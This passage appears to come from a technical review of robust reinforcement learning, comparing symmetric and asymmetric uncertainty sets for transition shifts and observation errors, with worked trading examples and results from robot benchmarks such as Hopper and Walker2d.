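All three robust agents compute 5.12 when the shift is harmful, so their uncertainty sets can't explain any difference between them in that case. Testing whether an ellipse reduces needless caution also requires simulating situations in which market impact helps the agent, such as when its purchases raise the price of shares it will sell later.

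The ellipse and the ball around the corrected model also agree when the shift helps. With three prices, they have the same penalty whenever the value steadily rises or falls with the price. Ma and Huang's setup has three execution prices, so it can't distinguish an elliptic set from a norm ball with a better centre, but a setup with more price levels can. In their five-price example, with the upward shift u₁ and sets matched in the same way, the penalty for the trader who gains from a rise is 1.6ε for the ellipse and 6.6ε for the ball around the corrected model.

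The analyst should estimate the shift from data that the final test doesn't use. Another way to include market impact is to train in a market that reacts to the agent's orders. Zhang and Yu propose this in *An Interactive Simulation Framework by Ensemble Imitation Learning Agents* because tests on fixed historical data ignore how an agent's trades affect prices. Ma and Huang avoid such training because good market data are scarce and realistic simulators are expensive. But they already have a simulator for their test, so they could train an agent in it on the earlier year's data. Its results would show how much an agent can gain by anticipating market impact.

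Another agent should use an ellipse that points the wrong way, with the foci for buying and selling swapped. If knowing the direction helps, this agent should do worse than the one with the correct ellipse. If it does equally well, the benefit has another cause, such as a shorter planning horizon or a lucky training run. The analyst should also run all the agents in a simulator where market impact goes the opposite way, to see what happens when the assumed direction is wrong.

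Each agent needs the same number of tuning attempts, on a separate period that includes market impact. If the standard deviation between training runs is about 1.2, ten runs per agent would give a standard error of about 0.5 for the difference between two average Sharpe ratios. But more runs can't make up for a short test period. Reducing the standard error of a single Sharpe ratio from 1.4 to 0.5 takes about four years of test data.

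## Does shape matter when the agent's observations are perturbed?

Ma and Huang's agents always see the true prices, but a price feed can be wrong even when the market behaves as the model predicts. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) models observation errors with a state-adversarial MDP. In each state s, an adversary picks a reading from a set B(s), the policy acts on that reading, and the environment transitions from the true state.

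Opposite perturbations of the transitions have opposite effects on the expected value, but an error in an observation reduces that value only by changing the agent's action. Suppose our trader receives an estimate of what buying is worth and buys if it is above 5.5, the value of the safe alternative. If buying is worth 6, an estimate that is 0.6 too low makes the trader refuse and lose 0.5, while one that is 0.6 too high changes nothing. If buying is worth 5.2, the low estimate changes nothing, and the high one makes the trader buy and lose 0.3.

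The harmful direction of error therefore depends on the true state. An agent that passes through both states needs protection against errors in both directions, unless its sensor errs in only one.

Finding a good policy is also harder than with (s,a)-rectangular transition sets. Reinforcement learning can find the worst adversary for a fixed policy. But there may be no optimal policy that uses only the current observation, as *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes.

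### One budget for unlike readings

According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), most work on this problem uses an ℓ∞ ball around the true state, which allows each reading to be wrong by at most ε in either direction. A robot's readings include heights, angles and speeds, so the same ε can be a serious error in one and trivial in another.

Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, show this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forwards. They trained a policy with PPO, then added a constant error to one of the robot's 11 readings at a time. Without any error, the average total reward over 20 episodes was 3,548. The table shows the reward for four of the readings.

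| Reading | Error of 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height | 3,283 | 2,169 | 1,501 | 1,094 |
| Torso angle | 3,581 | 3,576 | 3,469 | 3,584 |
| Vertical speed | 3,435 | 3,035 | 1,968 | 995 |
| Torso's angular velocity | 3,476 | 3,396 | 1,627 | 415 |

An error of 0.3 in the height reading reduces the reward by more than half, but the same error in the torso angle barely reduces it. Height is the most sensitive of the 11 readings for errors up to 0.3, but at 0.4 the torso's angular velocity is. The test used only positive errors, so it doesn't show whether a height reading that is too low would be equally harmful.

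One remedy is to measure each error relative to the reading's usual variation. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library of robust learning algorithms, includes a test that adds noise to each reading with a tenth of that reading's standard deviation. This removes differences in units but does not account for how much the policy relies on each reading. Some inputs may need no budget. *OmniPiano* (2026), a set of piano-playing tasks for simulated hands, perturbs the observed states of the hands and piano but leaves the fingering targets unchanged.

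### A separate budget for each reading

Chen, Liu and Katz start from a finished policy and a tolerance β, the largest loss of discounted return that the analyst will accept. In state s, they allow reading i to be wrong by at most rᵢ(s). They choose these budgets to

maximise the average of Σ rᵢ(s), subject to no adversary within the budgets lowering the return by more than β

The average runs over the states that the undisturbed policy visits, with less weight on later steps because of discounting.

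The derivation uses the advantage A(s,a), which measures how much better action a is than the policy's average action in state s. The loss of return equals −1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage of the disturbed policy's actions. To keep the loss of return within β, the average loss per step may therefore be at most (1 − γ)β. With γ = 0.99 and β = 40, this limit is 0.4.

A robot with perturbed observations visits different states, and the analyst can't tell which ones without knowing the attack. Chen, Liu and Katz therefore average the loss over the states the unperturbed policy visits. To compensate, they add to this estimate α times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the perturbed and unperturbed action probabilities. An error that greatly changes the robot's behaviour then raises the estimated loss even if its immediate effect looks harmless.

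For a small error δ, a second-order approximation gives

estimated loss ≈ ½ δᵀHδ − g·δ

Here gᵢ is the rate at which the value rises with reading i, through the action it leads to. The matrix H describes how the damage accelerates as the error grows, and it includes the penalty for changed behaviour. Chen, Liu and Katz replace H with a diagonal matrix M that never gives a smaller loss. Its entry Mᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of H, plus a small constant. Each reading now contributes separately, and the worst error within the budgets costs at most

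Σ [ ½ Mᵢrᵢ² + |gᵢ|rᵢ ]

At the optimum, a little more budget must cost the same for every reading, since otherwise the analyst could move budget from an expensive reading to a cheap one. If κ denotes this common cost, then Mᵢrᵢ + |gᵢ| = κ, and so

rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / Mᵢ(s)

Substituting these budgets into the constraint gives

κ² = [ 2(1 − γ)β + E Σ gᵢ²/Mᵢ ] / E Σ 1/Mᵢ

where E denotes the average over states. A program estimates κ once from undisturbed runs. After that it needs only g and M for the current state, so it can compute a new set at every step.

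The budgets still depend on the units of the readings, because the objective adds up errors measured in different units. Recording height in centimetres instead of metres would give it a much larger share of the tolerance. Dividing each reading by its normal variation beforehand removes this dependence.

### The evaluation

Chen, Liu and Katz tested the sets on Hopper and on two simulated two-legged robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They trained policies for each robot with four algorithms:

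- PPO, which has no special protection against wrong readings
- SA-PPO-SGLD, which penalises the policy for acting differently when its readings change slightly, and finds such changes with a noisy gradient search
- ATLA-PPO, which trains the policy and a learned adversary in turn
- WocaR-PPO, which also estimates the policy's worst-case value and uses it in training

Four attackers then chose errors within each set. The random attacker draws them at random, and the critic attacker looks for the reading with the lowest estimated value. MAD looks for the reading that changes the action probabilities most. PA-AD learns which action would do the most harm and then searches for a reading that makes the agent take that action.

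The table gives the largest loss of discounted return caused by any of the four attackers, averaged over four training runs. The last three columns are for Chen, Liu and Katz's sets.

| Robot and algorithm | Undisturbed return | Loss, ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.2 | Loss, β = 5 | Loss, β = 20 | Loss, β = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, PPO | 269.2 | 198.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 21.0 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO-SGLD | 256.4 | 28.4 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 30.8 |
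| Hopper, ATLA-PPO | 257.5 | 136.8 | 1.0 | 24.5 | 127.7 |
| Hopper, WocaR-PPO | 267.9 | 151.7 | 2.7 | 9.3 | 21.7 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 421.5 | 399.2 | 12.3 | 17.2 | 34.2 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO-SGLD | 349.4 | 11.6 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 22.4 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA-PPO | 345.7 | 259.1 | −2.2 | 13.4 | 26.1 |
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-PPO | 331.4 | 44.4 | 1.8 | 19.9 | 44.4 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 278.5 | 205.3 | 2.8 | 60.5 | 105.6 |
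| Walker2d, SA-PPO-SGLD | 298.3 | 128.9 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 128.3 |
| Walker2d, ATLA-PPO | 276.7 | 191.5 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Walker2d, WocaR-PPO | 287.9 | 139.0 | 5.6 | 16.7 | 50.0 |

On HalfCheetah, policies lost between 11.6 and 399.2 under the ℓ∞ ball, depending on the algorithm, and between 22.4 and 44.4 under the new sets with a tolerance of 40. Across all tests, including those with β = 10, the loss stayed within the tolerance in 37 of 48 settings (77%). Seven of the 11 failures were on Walker2d, where the SA-PPO-SGLD policy lost 128.3 with a tolerance of 40.

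The comparison favours the new sets, because Chen, Liu and Katz chose α separately for each robot and algorithm but used the same values of ε for all. An analyst could also tune ε to each policy. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for agents that see the state only through uncertain observations, looking for the largest uniform error in the observation probabilities that keeps a policy's value above a threshold. Enlarging the ball cannot raise the worst-case value, so a bisection search can find this error. Unequal budgets should allow a larger set for the same threshold, but testing this requires a tuned ball as the baseline.

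The results for small tolerances are mostly noise. On HalfCheetah, PPO lost 12.3 with a tolerance of 5 but only 3.9 with a tolerance of 10, even though the larger set contains the smaller one. The four attackers may also have missed the worst error, so the true worst-case losses may be larger than those in the table.

### Why some sets were too large

The results depend heavily on α. On Hopper with a tolerance of 40, reducing α from 0.2 to 0.15 raised the WocaR-PPO policy's loss from 21.7 to 189.0. The ATLA-PPO policy lost 127.7 with the chosen α of 0.0075 but would have lost 17.7 with 0.02.

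Chen, Liu and Katz link such failures to budgets that reach an upper limit of 2.5, where the formula for rᵢ no longer holds. But only 0.3% of the budgets reached the limit in the ATLA-PPO case, compared with 7.5% for SA-PPO-SGLD, which stayed within the tolerance. The percentage of budgets at the limit is therefore not a reliable warning of failure.

They also prove a bound on the excess loss, assuming that the constraint holds before any second-order approximation:

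excess over β ≤ γ²G² / [ 2α(1 − γ)³ ]

where G is the largest absolute advantage. If G is 1, α is 0.15 and γ is 0.99, the bound is about 3.3 million. The undisturbed return of the PPO policy on Hopper is 269, so the bound gives no practical protection.

Even a loss within the tolerance can be serious, because discounting gives little weight to later failures. With γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps ahead counts for 0.7% of its full value. On Hopper with a tolerance of 40, the PA-AD attack lowered the SA-PPO-SGLD policy's discounted return by 12% but its undiscounted reward by 63%, from 3,203 to 1,198. Chen, Liu and Katz suggest using average reward instead of discounted return.

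### Restoring the sign

The budgets differ between readings, but each allows errors equally far above and below the true value, so the box is still point-symmetric. Like the sensitivity-based sets for simulator parameters, the box uses the size of a derivative and discards its sign. The worst-case loss contains |gᵢ| instead of gᵢ, which is correct for a symmetric box because the adversary can choose whichever direction is harmful.

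To keep the sign, we can let the error in reading i range from −lᵢ to +uᵢ. Suppose gᵢ is positive, so that a low reading does more harm than a high one. The losses at the two ends are

½ Mᵢlᵢ² + gᵢlᵢ and ½ Mᵢuᵢ² − gᵢuᵢ

If one end costs less than the other, we can extend it without raising the worst loss. The widest interval therefore has equal losses at both ends. Maximising the total width of the box for the same tolerance then gives

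lᵢ = (κ − gᵢ) / Mᵢ and uᵢ = (κ + gᵢ) / Mᵢ

The harm at both ends is (κ² − gᵢ²)/(2Mᵢ), the same as at the edge of the symmetric box, so κ doesn't change. The new box contains the old one and extends 2gᵢ/Mᵢ further on the less harmful side, with no extra harm within the approximation. For example, if M is 1, g is 0.3 and κ is 0.5, the symmetric interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2 and the new one from −0.2 to 0.8.

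If gᵢ exceeds κ, the original formula gives a negative budget, which Chen, Liu and Katz raise to 0.001. The version with signs instead gives a one-sided interval from 0 to 2gᵢ/Mᵢ, and the analyst has to recompute κ for the other readings.

Suppose a sensor can err in only one direction. Removing the impossible side of the interval doesn't allow larger errors on the other side, because each side already had to meet the tolerance by itself. The one-sided set keeps the original budget, (κ − |gᵢ|)/Mᵢ, if the possible errors are the harmful ones, and the larger budget, (κ + |gᵢ|)/Mᵢ, if they are the less harmful ones.

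The difference is small when the policy's action is already nearly the best one, because small changes to the action then raise the value very little and g is close to zero. The reported values of κ give a rough estimate of g. By the formula above, κ² grows linearly with β, and its value at β = 0 is a weighted average of gᵢ². For PPO on Hopper, κ is 0.458 at β = 5 and 1.279 at β = 40, which implies a typical |gᵢ| of about 0.08. For SA-PPO-SGLD on Walker2d, κ is 0.051 and 0.116 at the same values of β, which implies a typical |gᵢ| of about 0.03. These two cases have the smallest and largest asymmetry of the 12 combinations.

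| Policy | Less harmful side ÷ harmful side, β = 5 | β = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO on Hopper | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| SA-PPO-SGLD on Walker2d | 4.5 | 1.8 |

The sign therefore matters most for small tolerances.

Chen, Liu and Katz use their sets only to test finished policies, and leave training to future work. Knowing the direction of the error could help more in training, because the policy can then learn to correct for it. If the trader's feed can be up to 0.6 too low but never too high, it shows between 5.4 and 6 when buying is worth 6, and between 4.6 and 5.2 when buying is worth 5.2. A trader who buys whenever the reading is above 5.3 is always right. If the feed could also be up to 0.6 too high, the two ranges would overlap and no threshold would always work.

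### Errors that sensors actually make

The gradient shows which errors are harmful, but not which ones a sensor is likely to make. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) studies a policy that decides when to pause and restart prostate cancer treatment, based on a blood marker called PSA. A wrong reading can dangerously delay a restart that the treatment rules require. If treatment restarts when PSA rises, only a reading that is too low causes this delay, but the paper allows errors of up to ε in both directions.

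The paper applies this limit to the logarithm of PSA. With ε = 0.5, the measured PSA could be up to 65% too high but only 39% too low. A set of observation errors can therefore be symmetric on one scale and asymmetric on another.

If the analyst knows how a sensor's errors are distributed, the set can use that distribution directly. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, replace the ball with a prior distribution p over readings and charge the adversary for departing from it. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst adversary chooses each reading with probability proportional to

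p(reading) × exp(−value/λ)

where the value is that of the action the reading leads to, and λ sets the size of the charge. This is the observation counterpart of the soft penalty for transitions. If the trader's feed is correct 90% of the time and 0.6 too low otherwise, an adversary with λ = 0.25 makes the low reading occur 45% of the time when buying is worth 6. It can never produce a reading that is too high, because the prior gives such readings zero probability. The method therefore allows one-sided errors without a special formula, but the analyst has to supply the prior.

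Errors in different readings may also be related. Separate budgets don't account for this, and Chen, Liu and Katz leave it to future work. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021), which is about classification, not reinforcement learning, measures perturbations by their Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the readings vary together. Suppose two readings each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a distance of about 1.03, while raising one and lowering the other by 1 gives about 4.47. The set therefore excludes most combinations in which the readings contradict each other, but it is a centred ellipsoid, so it is still point-symmetric.

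For images, even an ellipsoid may describe realistic changes poorly. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that recent defences can withstand perturbations from large ℓp balls, so it uses an image-generating model to produce the perturbations.

Errors can also persist over time. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) trains small drones to keep apart when their position data are unreliable. The robust policy kept larger distances than the nominal policy at every level of corruption. But the errors in these tests were independent from one step to the next, although, according to the paper, real attacks on satellite navigation are typically correlated. This matters for any agent that combines readings over time, because averaging 25 readings reduces independent errors of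 5 metres to about 1 metre but leaves a constant 5-metre offset unchanged.

Kraske and colleagues treat fixed and changing observation errors separately. In their "sticky" version, the error in the observation probabilities depends only on the state and action and stays the same throughout, as with a badly calibrated sensor. In the "non-sticky" version, the error can change with the history, which gives the adversary more freedom. The non-sticky assumption is less realistic, but their algorithm takes polynomial time under it and may take exponential time under the sticky one.

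Standard tests still include few errors with a fixed direction. The *RobustRLlib* toolbox can keep a random sensor offset constant for a whole episode, but its main comparison of disturbances uses five observation tests, all symmetric around the true reading. The action tests, by contrast, include a constant offset of +0.05 on every motor. A version of ATLA-PPO with memory and a penalty for unstable decisions did best on the observation tests.

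## What protection does an asymmetric set give up?

A policy's robust value is a lower bound on its return only for the models in the uncertainty set. An asymmetric set contains some shifts but not their opposites, so its guarantee depends on an assumption about each shift it leaves out.

### What the guarantee covers

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) stresses that the guarantee is meaningful only if the set contains the true model with a chosen probability. The analyst can't check the guarantee by computing the policy's true value, because that would require knowing the true distribution (*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, 2026).

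Leaving a model out of the set is harmless if the model never occurs, or if the policy still earns at least its robust value under it. For example, a set that runs from no shift to d excludes the shift −d. That shift is favourable for the trader who must buy more, so the bound of 5.2 still holds. For the trader who gains from a rise, the robust value is 6, but −d lowers the real value to 5.2, so the guarantee fails if that shift occurs.

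A confidence level doesn't account for the chance that the assumed direction, d, is wrong unless the analyst includes that chance in the calculation. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a 95% confidence level refers to the possible transition models. If the analyst considers only models that shift towards d, the 95% therefore assumes that d is correct. If there is a 10% chance that d is wrong, the overall confidence may be as low as 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%.

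A one-sided set can also remove a useful warning. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* notes that a decision-maker who finds the guaranteed return too low may decide to collect more data. A guarantee of 5.2, below the safe alternative's 5.5, might prompt the trader to collect more data, but a guarantee of 6 would not.

### When the direction is wrong

The next table compares two agents trained for the trader who gains from a rise. The agent trained with the ball takes the safe alternative, and the agent trained with the one-sided set buys.

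| True shift | Return with the ball | Return with the one-sided set | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| d | 5.5 | 6.8 | +1.3 |
| None | 5.5 | 6 | +0.5 |
| −d | 5.5 | 5.2 | −0.3 |

Suppose the true shift is always either d or −d, and is −d with probability w. The two agents do equally well on average when 1.3(1 − w) = 0.3w, which gives w ≈ 0.81, so the agent with the one-sided set does better on average unless the shift is −d more than 81% of the time. But its guarantee of at least 6 does not hold if −d is possible, and its return under −d is 0.8 below that guarantee.

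The figure of 81% comes from invented numbers, but part of the result is general. Let g be the advantage of buying over the safe alternative under the nominal model, and let e be the amount by which the shift changes the value of buying. For e greater than g, the break-even probability is

w = ½ + g/(2e)

This is above one half whenever buying is the better choice under the nominal model, because d and −d average to no shift when they are equally likely.

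If wrong-way shifts are larger, an asymmetric set can lose more than it gains. Suppose a purchase usually shifts the probabilities by d/4, which makes buying worth 6.2. Sometimes the seller knows of bad news and every rise turns into a fall. The shift is then −2.5d, the probabilities are (0, 0.5, 0.5), and buying is worth 4. An asymmetric set from no shift to d/4 gives buying a robust value of 6, so the trader buys. Buying earns 0.7 more than the safe alternative if the shift is d/4 and 1.5 less if it is −2.5d. A symmetric set that contains −2.5d gives buying a robust value of 4, so the trader declines.

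The one-sided set now does worse on average if the direction is wrong more than 32% of the time. If the safe alternative is worth 5.9, that threshold falls to 14%. Symmetry alone would not protect the trader. A ball just large enough to contain d/4 gives buying a robust value of 5.8, so a trader whose safe alternative is worth 5.5 would still buy.

Errors in the direction also accumulate. In the earlier example, where the trader can stay in the market or leave and earn nothing, the one-sided set gives staying a robust value of 5 when γ = 0.9, but staying is worth −2.2 if −d occurs in every period. With γ = 0.99, the values are 50 and −29.2.

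A trader who watches the results could limit this loss. Grand-Clément gives an example in which one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent doesn't know which. If the agent can't use past observations, its best strategy is to choose at random each time, which gives a return of 2.37 when γ is 0.9. If it can choose at random once and then repeat or switch its choice depending on the result, its return is 4.29.

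One observation is enough to settle the question in that example, but prices are noisier. Four more falls than rises are about 30 times as likely under −d as under d, and if −d is true, that excess takes about 20 periods on average to appear. With γ = 0.9, those 20 periods account for 88% of the weight in the return, so the warning comes too late to help much. With γ = 0.99, they account for only 18%, and stopping then would avoid most of the loss.

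### Guarding part of the other side

An analyst who is fairly sure of the direction can include a fraction k of the opposite shift, so that the set runs from −kd to d. For the trader who gains from a rise, buying has a robust value of 6 − 0.8k, and the trader buys if k is below 0.625. For the trader who must buy more, the robust value stays at 5.2 for every k from 0 to 1.

| k | Robust value of buying | Decision | Return if the shift is −d |
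| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | buy | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 5.8 | buy | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | buy | 5.2 |
| 0.75 | 5.4 | decline | 5.5 |
| 1 | 5.2 | decline | 5.5 |

Raising k from 0 to 0.5 makes the guarantee more accurate but doesn't reduce the loss under −d, because the trader still buys. The increase would change the decision if the safe alternative were worth, say, 5.7.

A positive k is hard to justify by average return alone. If d and −d are the only possible shifts, buying is worth 6 + 0.8(1 − 2w) on average, which equals 6 − 0.8k when k = 2w − 1. This k is positive only if the direction is wrong more than half the time. If the direction is more reliable than that, an analyst who chooses a positive k gives up some average return for a guarantee that covers more cases.

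Even with a positive k, the guarantee does not cover shifts beyond −kd. *Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games* (2019) criticises ordinary robust solutions for ignoring values outside the set. Globalized robust optimisation addresses this with two sets. As *Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples* (2022) describes it, the constraints must hold throughout an inner set, but they may be violated in a larger outer set, up to a limit that depends on the distance from the inner set.

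Applied to returns, this idea gives the value

min over u in the outer set of [ value under u + α × distance from u to the inner set ]

Suppose the inner set runs from no shift to d, the outer set runs from −d to d, and distance is measured in multiples of d. With α = 0.5, buying has a value of 5.7. The return is then guaranteed to be at least 5.7 in the inner set, 5.45 under −d/2 and 5.2 under −d. An ordinary set with k = 0.375 also gives a value of 5.7, but it gives no bound for shifts below −0.375d. Setting α to zero gives the symmetric set's value of 5.2, and any α of 0.8 or more gives the one-sided set's value of 6.

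*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) also aims for a guarantee that weakens smoothly as the prediction error grows, but it measures performance by regret, which is how far a decision falls short of the best one for what actually happened.

Most work on the trade-off between robustness and performance varies the size of the set, not its asymmetry. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses a Kullback-Leibler set with limit ε and bounds the difference between a policy's nominal and robust values by a constant times √ε. In the share-price example, reducing ε to a quarter of the value needed to include d roughly halves the penalty.

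The bound also limits how far the best robust policy's nominal return can fall below the best nominal return. The robust policy's nominal return is at least its robust value, which is at least the robust value of the nominally best policy, and that value is at most a constant times √ε below the best nominal return. But ε does not distinguish between directions, so in the example a smaller ε reduces protection against both d and −d, while a smaller k reduces it only against −d.

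### How the direction goes wrong

The direction may depend on the action, so Ma and Huang reverse it for sales. Suppose a trader sells some shares, keeps the rest, and still values the next prices at (10, 6, 2). If the analyst uses the purchase direction for every action, the robust value of selling is 6, but the sale causes −d, so its actual value is 5.2.

Whether a price rise is favourable also depends on the trader's position. A set that allows only price rises remains correct when the trader switches from owning shares to shorting them, because the robust Bellman equation uses the new values. An analyst who describes the shift as "favourable" rather than as a rise has to reverse its direction after the switch.

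The direction can also change over time. Ma and Huang describe market impact as temporary, which implies that the price later moves back. An agent that buys shares and sells them immediately may experience only the rise, while one that holds them longer also experiences the fall. The set needs a state variable for the time since the last purchase, or it will apply the wrong direction to some later transitions.

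Fitting the direction to the data that trained the policy creates another risk. Suppose purchases have no effect, and the analyst observes 20 of them and sets the direction to whichever is more common, rises or falls. Chance alone will then produce an apparent shift of about 0.63d on average. If the analyst also tests the direction on those 20 observations, they will seem to confirm it. A policy tuned on them may even appear to profit from the shift.

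An opponent can also exploit the unguarded side. If other traders notice that the agent never allows for a fall after buying, they can sell to it when they expect one. The chance that the assumed direction is wrong then depends on the agent's policy, so a frequency from past data no longer applies. Neither does the break-even figure of 81%, and the relevant value of buying is its worst case, 5.2.

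The sets of Chen, Liu and Katz provide similar information about attacks on observations. They help an analyst find weaknesses in a finished policy, such as a robot's greater sensitivity to errors when it is about to fall, but they could also help an attacker with access to the policy choose a target.

### Checking the direction

The analyst should first estimate the sign of the shift from data that did not influence the set or the policy. In trading, this means comparing price changes after the agent's purchases with price changes at similar times when the agent did not buy, separately for each action and holding period.

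Establishing that the shift is positive may take a lot of data. If the nominal probabilities are known and the real shift is d, about 100 purchases give a 90% chance that the lower 95% confidence limit on the shift is above zero. If the real shift is d/4, the same chance requires about 1,700 purchases.

The estimate also helps to choose k. Suppose the held-out data contain 100 purchases, followed by 30 rises, 46 flat prices and 24 falls. The estimated shift is 0.3d towards a rise, but its lower 95% limit is −0.3d, so the data do not rule out a shift of 0.3d towards a fall. If the set extends to d in the direction of a rise, k should therefore be at least 0.3. Buying then has a robust value of at most 5.76.

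The average shift can have the right sign even when large shifts in the opposite direction sometimes occur. For example, if the shift is d/4 in 95% of cases and −2.5d in the other 5%, the average is about +0.11d. The second check is therefore to test the finished policy outside the set, including on shifts in the opposite direction.

Kim and Sreenath test their method on the Walker2d robot on both sides of the nominal model. Each test multiplies the robot's mass, inertia, friction or motor torque by a factor from 0.5 to 1.5, while training covers 0.8 to 1.2. Each setting has five training runs. Their method performs about as well as ordinary PPO within the training range, but outside it PPO's returns collapse while their method's decline only modestly.

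The friction results show why it matters to test values both above and below the nominal one. Raising friction made no difference, so testing only higher values would have revealed nothing about the policy's robustness.

Their second task, in which a drone carries a weight on a cable, tests changes mainly in one direction. The weight is 0.5 kg, compared with at most 0.25 kg under normal conditions, the cable is 1 m long instead of at most 0.5 m, and the random forces can be twice as large.

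| Method | Tracking error, normal conditions | Tracking error, changed conditions | Crashes, changed conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt, which trains on the worst outcomes | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL, which trains against a learned opponent | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

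The tracking errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, so they understate how badly the other methods did. The crash rates are less certain than they look. Kim and Sreenath say they used 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. Even with no crashes in 20 episodes, the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses far more episodes to certify finished policies on a simulated navigation task. It runs 10,000 episodes for each of the nine combinations of three action noise levels and three observation noise levels. For each combination, it compares an upper limit on the failure rate with a 5% threshold. It makes each limit stricter because computing nine limits raises the chance that at least one is wrong. An analyst could do the same for a grid of shifts from −2d to 2d, but the certificates would apply only to the tested points.

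A fixed grid may miss the worst shift. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* therefore trains a new adversary against each finished policy at every radius, using 2,000 PPO updates. The adversary may still miss the worst case, so the measured return is an upper estimate of the robust value. A policy that fails this test has a real weakness, but passing doesn't show that it has none.

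Shifts that vary within an episode need a separate test. Zhang and colleagues include one test in which a physical quantity follows a random walk, and another in which all the quantities differ from their nominal values at once. Their main score averages returns over a range of values, so it can hide a failure on one side. In the share-price example, the average value of buying over all shifts from −d to d is 6, the same as with no shift. The analyst should therefore also report the lowest return on each side.

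The third check is to plot return against both the size of the set and its asymmetry. Existing studies usually vary only the size. In *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), training without robustness gives an average return of 0.366 in the nominal environment but only 0.037 under a large shift. A training radius of 0.2 raises the return under the shift to 0.254, and larger radii bring no clear further gain. Positive radii generally give about 0.33 to 0.35 in the nominal environment. On these figures, the policy trained with a radius of 0.2 does better on average if the large shift occurs more than roughly 7% to 14% of the time.

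The best radius depends on the task. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) finds that raising the radius from 0.2 to 0.6 increases returns by about 30% to 160%, depending on the kind of disturbance. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025), all the robust policies beat the non-robust one only when the disturbance exceeds 0.6.

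An asymmetric set can run from −kmd to md, where m is its size and k is its asymmetry. The table gives the robust value of buying.

| Size m | Gains from a rise, k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | Must buy more, any k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

For the trader who gains from a rise, a symmetric set of half the size (m = 0.5, k = 1) has the same robust value as a full-sized set with k = 0.5. But only the full-sized set protects the trader who must buy more. Without that protection, this trader would buy and receive 5.2. The analyst therefore needs a separate plot for each kind of position, showing the real returns under d, no shift and −d at every point.

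If the return under −d is unacceptable at the chosen point, the analyst should increase k until the decision changes. In the example, this happens when k × m reaches 0.625. A smaller increase would lower the stated guarantee but leave the trader with the same loss.
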